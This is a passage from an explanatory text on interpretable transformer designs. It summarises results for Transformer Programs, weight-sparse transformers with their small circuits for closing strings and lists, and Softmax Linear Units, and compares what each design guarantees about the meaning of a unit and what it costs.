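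Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven harder tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. They trained one version in which some heads and MLPs could use numerical variables and another in which all variables were categorical.

| Task | Accuracy with numerical variables | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| sort a sequence | 99.8% | 100.0% |
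| count how often each token occurs | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| list tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 64.1% |
| check one kind of bracket | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| check two kinds of brackets | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The programs also did well on some simple language tasks. One reached an F1 score of 76.1 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer trained on the same data. On four text classification tasks, the programs' accuracy ranged from 3 points below to 0.7 points above that of standard transformers. But on two of these tasks, a classifier that ignored word order came within half a point of the program, so those two hardly test whether a program can handle context.

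When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum input length and the number of different tokens to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but it fell further for the programs. In the hardest case, the gap was over 50 percentage points.

Training seems to be the main obstacle, because suitable programs exist. On these longer inputs, models trained from random weights reversed only 23% to 24% of tokens correctly. Friedman and colleagues then set by hand which variables each part should read and how the attention heads should match them, and trained the models to learn the rest. Two of the three runs reached 99.9%, and the third reached 80.8%.

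### A fixed role is not yet a concept

A coordinate in one of these programs always means that a particular variable has a particular value. This makes its role in the computation exact, but the value need not correspond to a concept. In the program for finding names, the model learned to divide its vocabulary of 10,000 words among the 32 values of each word variable. One value of the fourth variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another covers "during", "leader", "quoted", "manager" and "came". The second group has its own separate coordinate, just as the countries do, but that coordinate is polysemantic.

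The programs can also be hard to understand as a whole, even when we know what every variable contains. The best sorting program was 1,503 lines long, or 635 after automatic simplification. In a smaller one, a head searched for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling most later ones, a rule of thumb that works on short lists.

### Forcing most weights to be zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. They limited how many weights could be nonzero, but didn't assign variables to coordinates. Most of their models had 2,048 coordinates.

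After each step of the AdamW optimizer, the training procedure kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. It still computed gradients for all weights, so a zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. All weights could be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end, so each neuron was connected to only a few coordinates.

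This limit breaks the rotation symmetry. Suppose a neuron reads only coordinate 1, with weights (1, 0) on the first two coordinates. If we rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, its weights must become (0.71, 0.71) for it to receive the same input. A random rotation of the whole stream would give it 2,048 nonzero weights. The rotated model would still compute the same function, but with far more nonzero weights than the limit allows. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs preserves the number of zeros, but almost any other rotation removes them.

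The limit also means that diagonal features use up more of the available weights. If one neuron writes a feature and three others read it, the feature needs four weights if it lies on an axis and eight if it is spread over two coordinates. The extra four have to come from some other part of the computation. The theorem on sparse readouts uses the same idea, but Gao and colleagues apply it to all weights during training. The limit favours the axes that need the fewest connections, which may not match human concepts.

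Sparse weights should reduce superposition as well as misalignment. Researchers can widen a model without adding nonzero weights, which gives it more coordinates for its features. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model this way improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

Like the weights, a limit on activations singles out the axes. Whenever a part of the model reads from the stream or writes to it, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. The stream itself has no such limit, but its activations became sparser as the weights did.

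### Small circuits

To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to end a string that began with a double quote, using either a double or a single quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well, replacing everything outside it with average values.

Their circuits are unusually detailed. Each *node* is one MLP neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one coordinate at the point where a particular layer reads it or writes to it. Each *edge* is one nonzero weight. A neuron, the coordinate it reads, and the coordinate it writes to count as three nodes joined by two edges.

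On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits in ordinary models, but those were made of MLP neurons.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

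1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quote. A second is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. They write to separate coordinates, which then hold "this is a quote" and "which kind of quote".
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first coordinate to decide where to attend. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head finds the opening quote.
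3. The head copies the value of the second coordinate to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

At least on this task, two coordinates each stand for a simple concept that a programmer would recognise. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on all kinds of code from the training data, some still responded to only one concept, but others did not. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

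### A coordinate for nesting depth

A second circuit closes a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates, which an attention head combines into a single bracket detector. The head averages this detector over all tokens so far and writes the result to coordinate 1249. Gao and colleagues call this coordinate the list depth, a good label that can still mislead because the value is an average. If the value is high enough to count as nested, another head writes to coordinate 1079, which favours the double bracket.

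But an average also depends on the length of the text. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, even though it is deeper. Coordinate 1249 represents the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which matches nesting depth only when texts have similar lengths.

Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the complete model, not just the circuit, would make two errors. It would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it would treat a flat list as nested if an earlier comment contained unmatched brackets. Both predictions were right. Long nested lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, so that weakness isn't limited to sparse models.

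These predictions are better evidence than examples on which the coordinate is high, because they concern inputs that nobody used to find the circuit. They still don't show that coordinate 1249 does nothing else. The six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out other components with 1,217 more edges.

### The price of sparse weights

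Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect that better software could narrow this gap but not close it, and that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

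When the total number of weights is fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

The evidence for interpretability also has gaps. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were still too narrow. They also note that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model actually does.

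*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of coordinates. It studies one of Gao and colleagues' models and a pair of models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary, with Pythia-70M as a further comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes the connections clearer, but a weight can be part of several circuits and play a different role in each.

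### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose dictionary entries are the coordinates of the sparse model.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the ordinary model code with a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for quote type, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line should end with a colon.

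Even when the bridge works, it maps one coordinate of the sparse model to a *direction* in the ordinary model. That direction can involve all of the ordinary model's coordinates, so the bridge doesn't make them individually meaningful. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Encouraging readable neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made a much cheaper change, which affects MLP neurons instead of coordinates. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with

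SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

where *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax turns these into positive shares that add up to 1, and each input is multiplied by its own share. Large inputs therefore suppress small ones.

The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly unchanged, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter of its original length. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than one that lies on a single neuron.

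On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this disadvantage at every size up to 50 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

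The added LayerNorm may explain why the loss in performance disappeared. It rescales its input to a standard size, so when SoLU has shrunk a feature spread across many neurons and no stronger feature is present, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The model can still use such features, but a researcher who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm would barely see them.

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Its weak activations occurred on unrelated text much more often after LayerNorm than before it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by hand for this comparison, knowing which came from before LayerNorm and which from after, so the result could be biased.

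They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones. A design that pushes features to align with individual neurons can make the strong activations easier to interpret while moving other features into the weak ones.

### What guarantees the meaning?

| Design | What gives a unit its meaning | What can still go wrong | Main price |
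|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | the compiler assigns it | later training can change the encoding | someone must write the program |
| Transformer Programs | training can't mix variables | a value may group unrelated words | poor results on longer inputs |
| weight-sparse transformers | mixing uses up scarce weights | some nodes remain polysemantic | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| SoLU (MLP neurons only) | spread-out features shrink | LayerNorm can restore them | hidden features |

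The guarantee is strongest in Tracr, but it comes from the compiler's records rather than the architecture. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating a compiled model's stream would hide its variables without changing its outputs. A Transformer Program doesn't allow such a rotation, because each head must read whole variables. But words can still be grouped under a shared value in any way during training, so the guarantee covers the boundaries between variables but not what their values mean.

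The design of a weight-sparse transformer guarantees how many weights are zero, but it only makes single-concept coordinates likely. Similarly, in the toy ReLU networks, an axis could be special without its unit being monosemantic. The weaker guarantee also makes the design more flexible. Gao and colleagues did not have to specify quotes and nested lists as concepts in advance or reserve coordinates for them.
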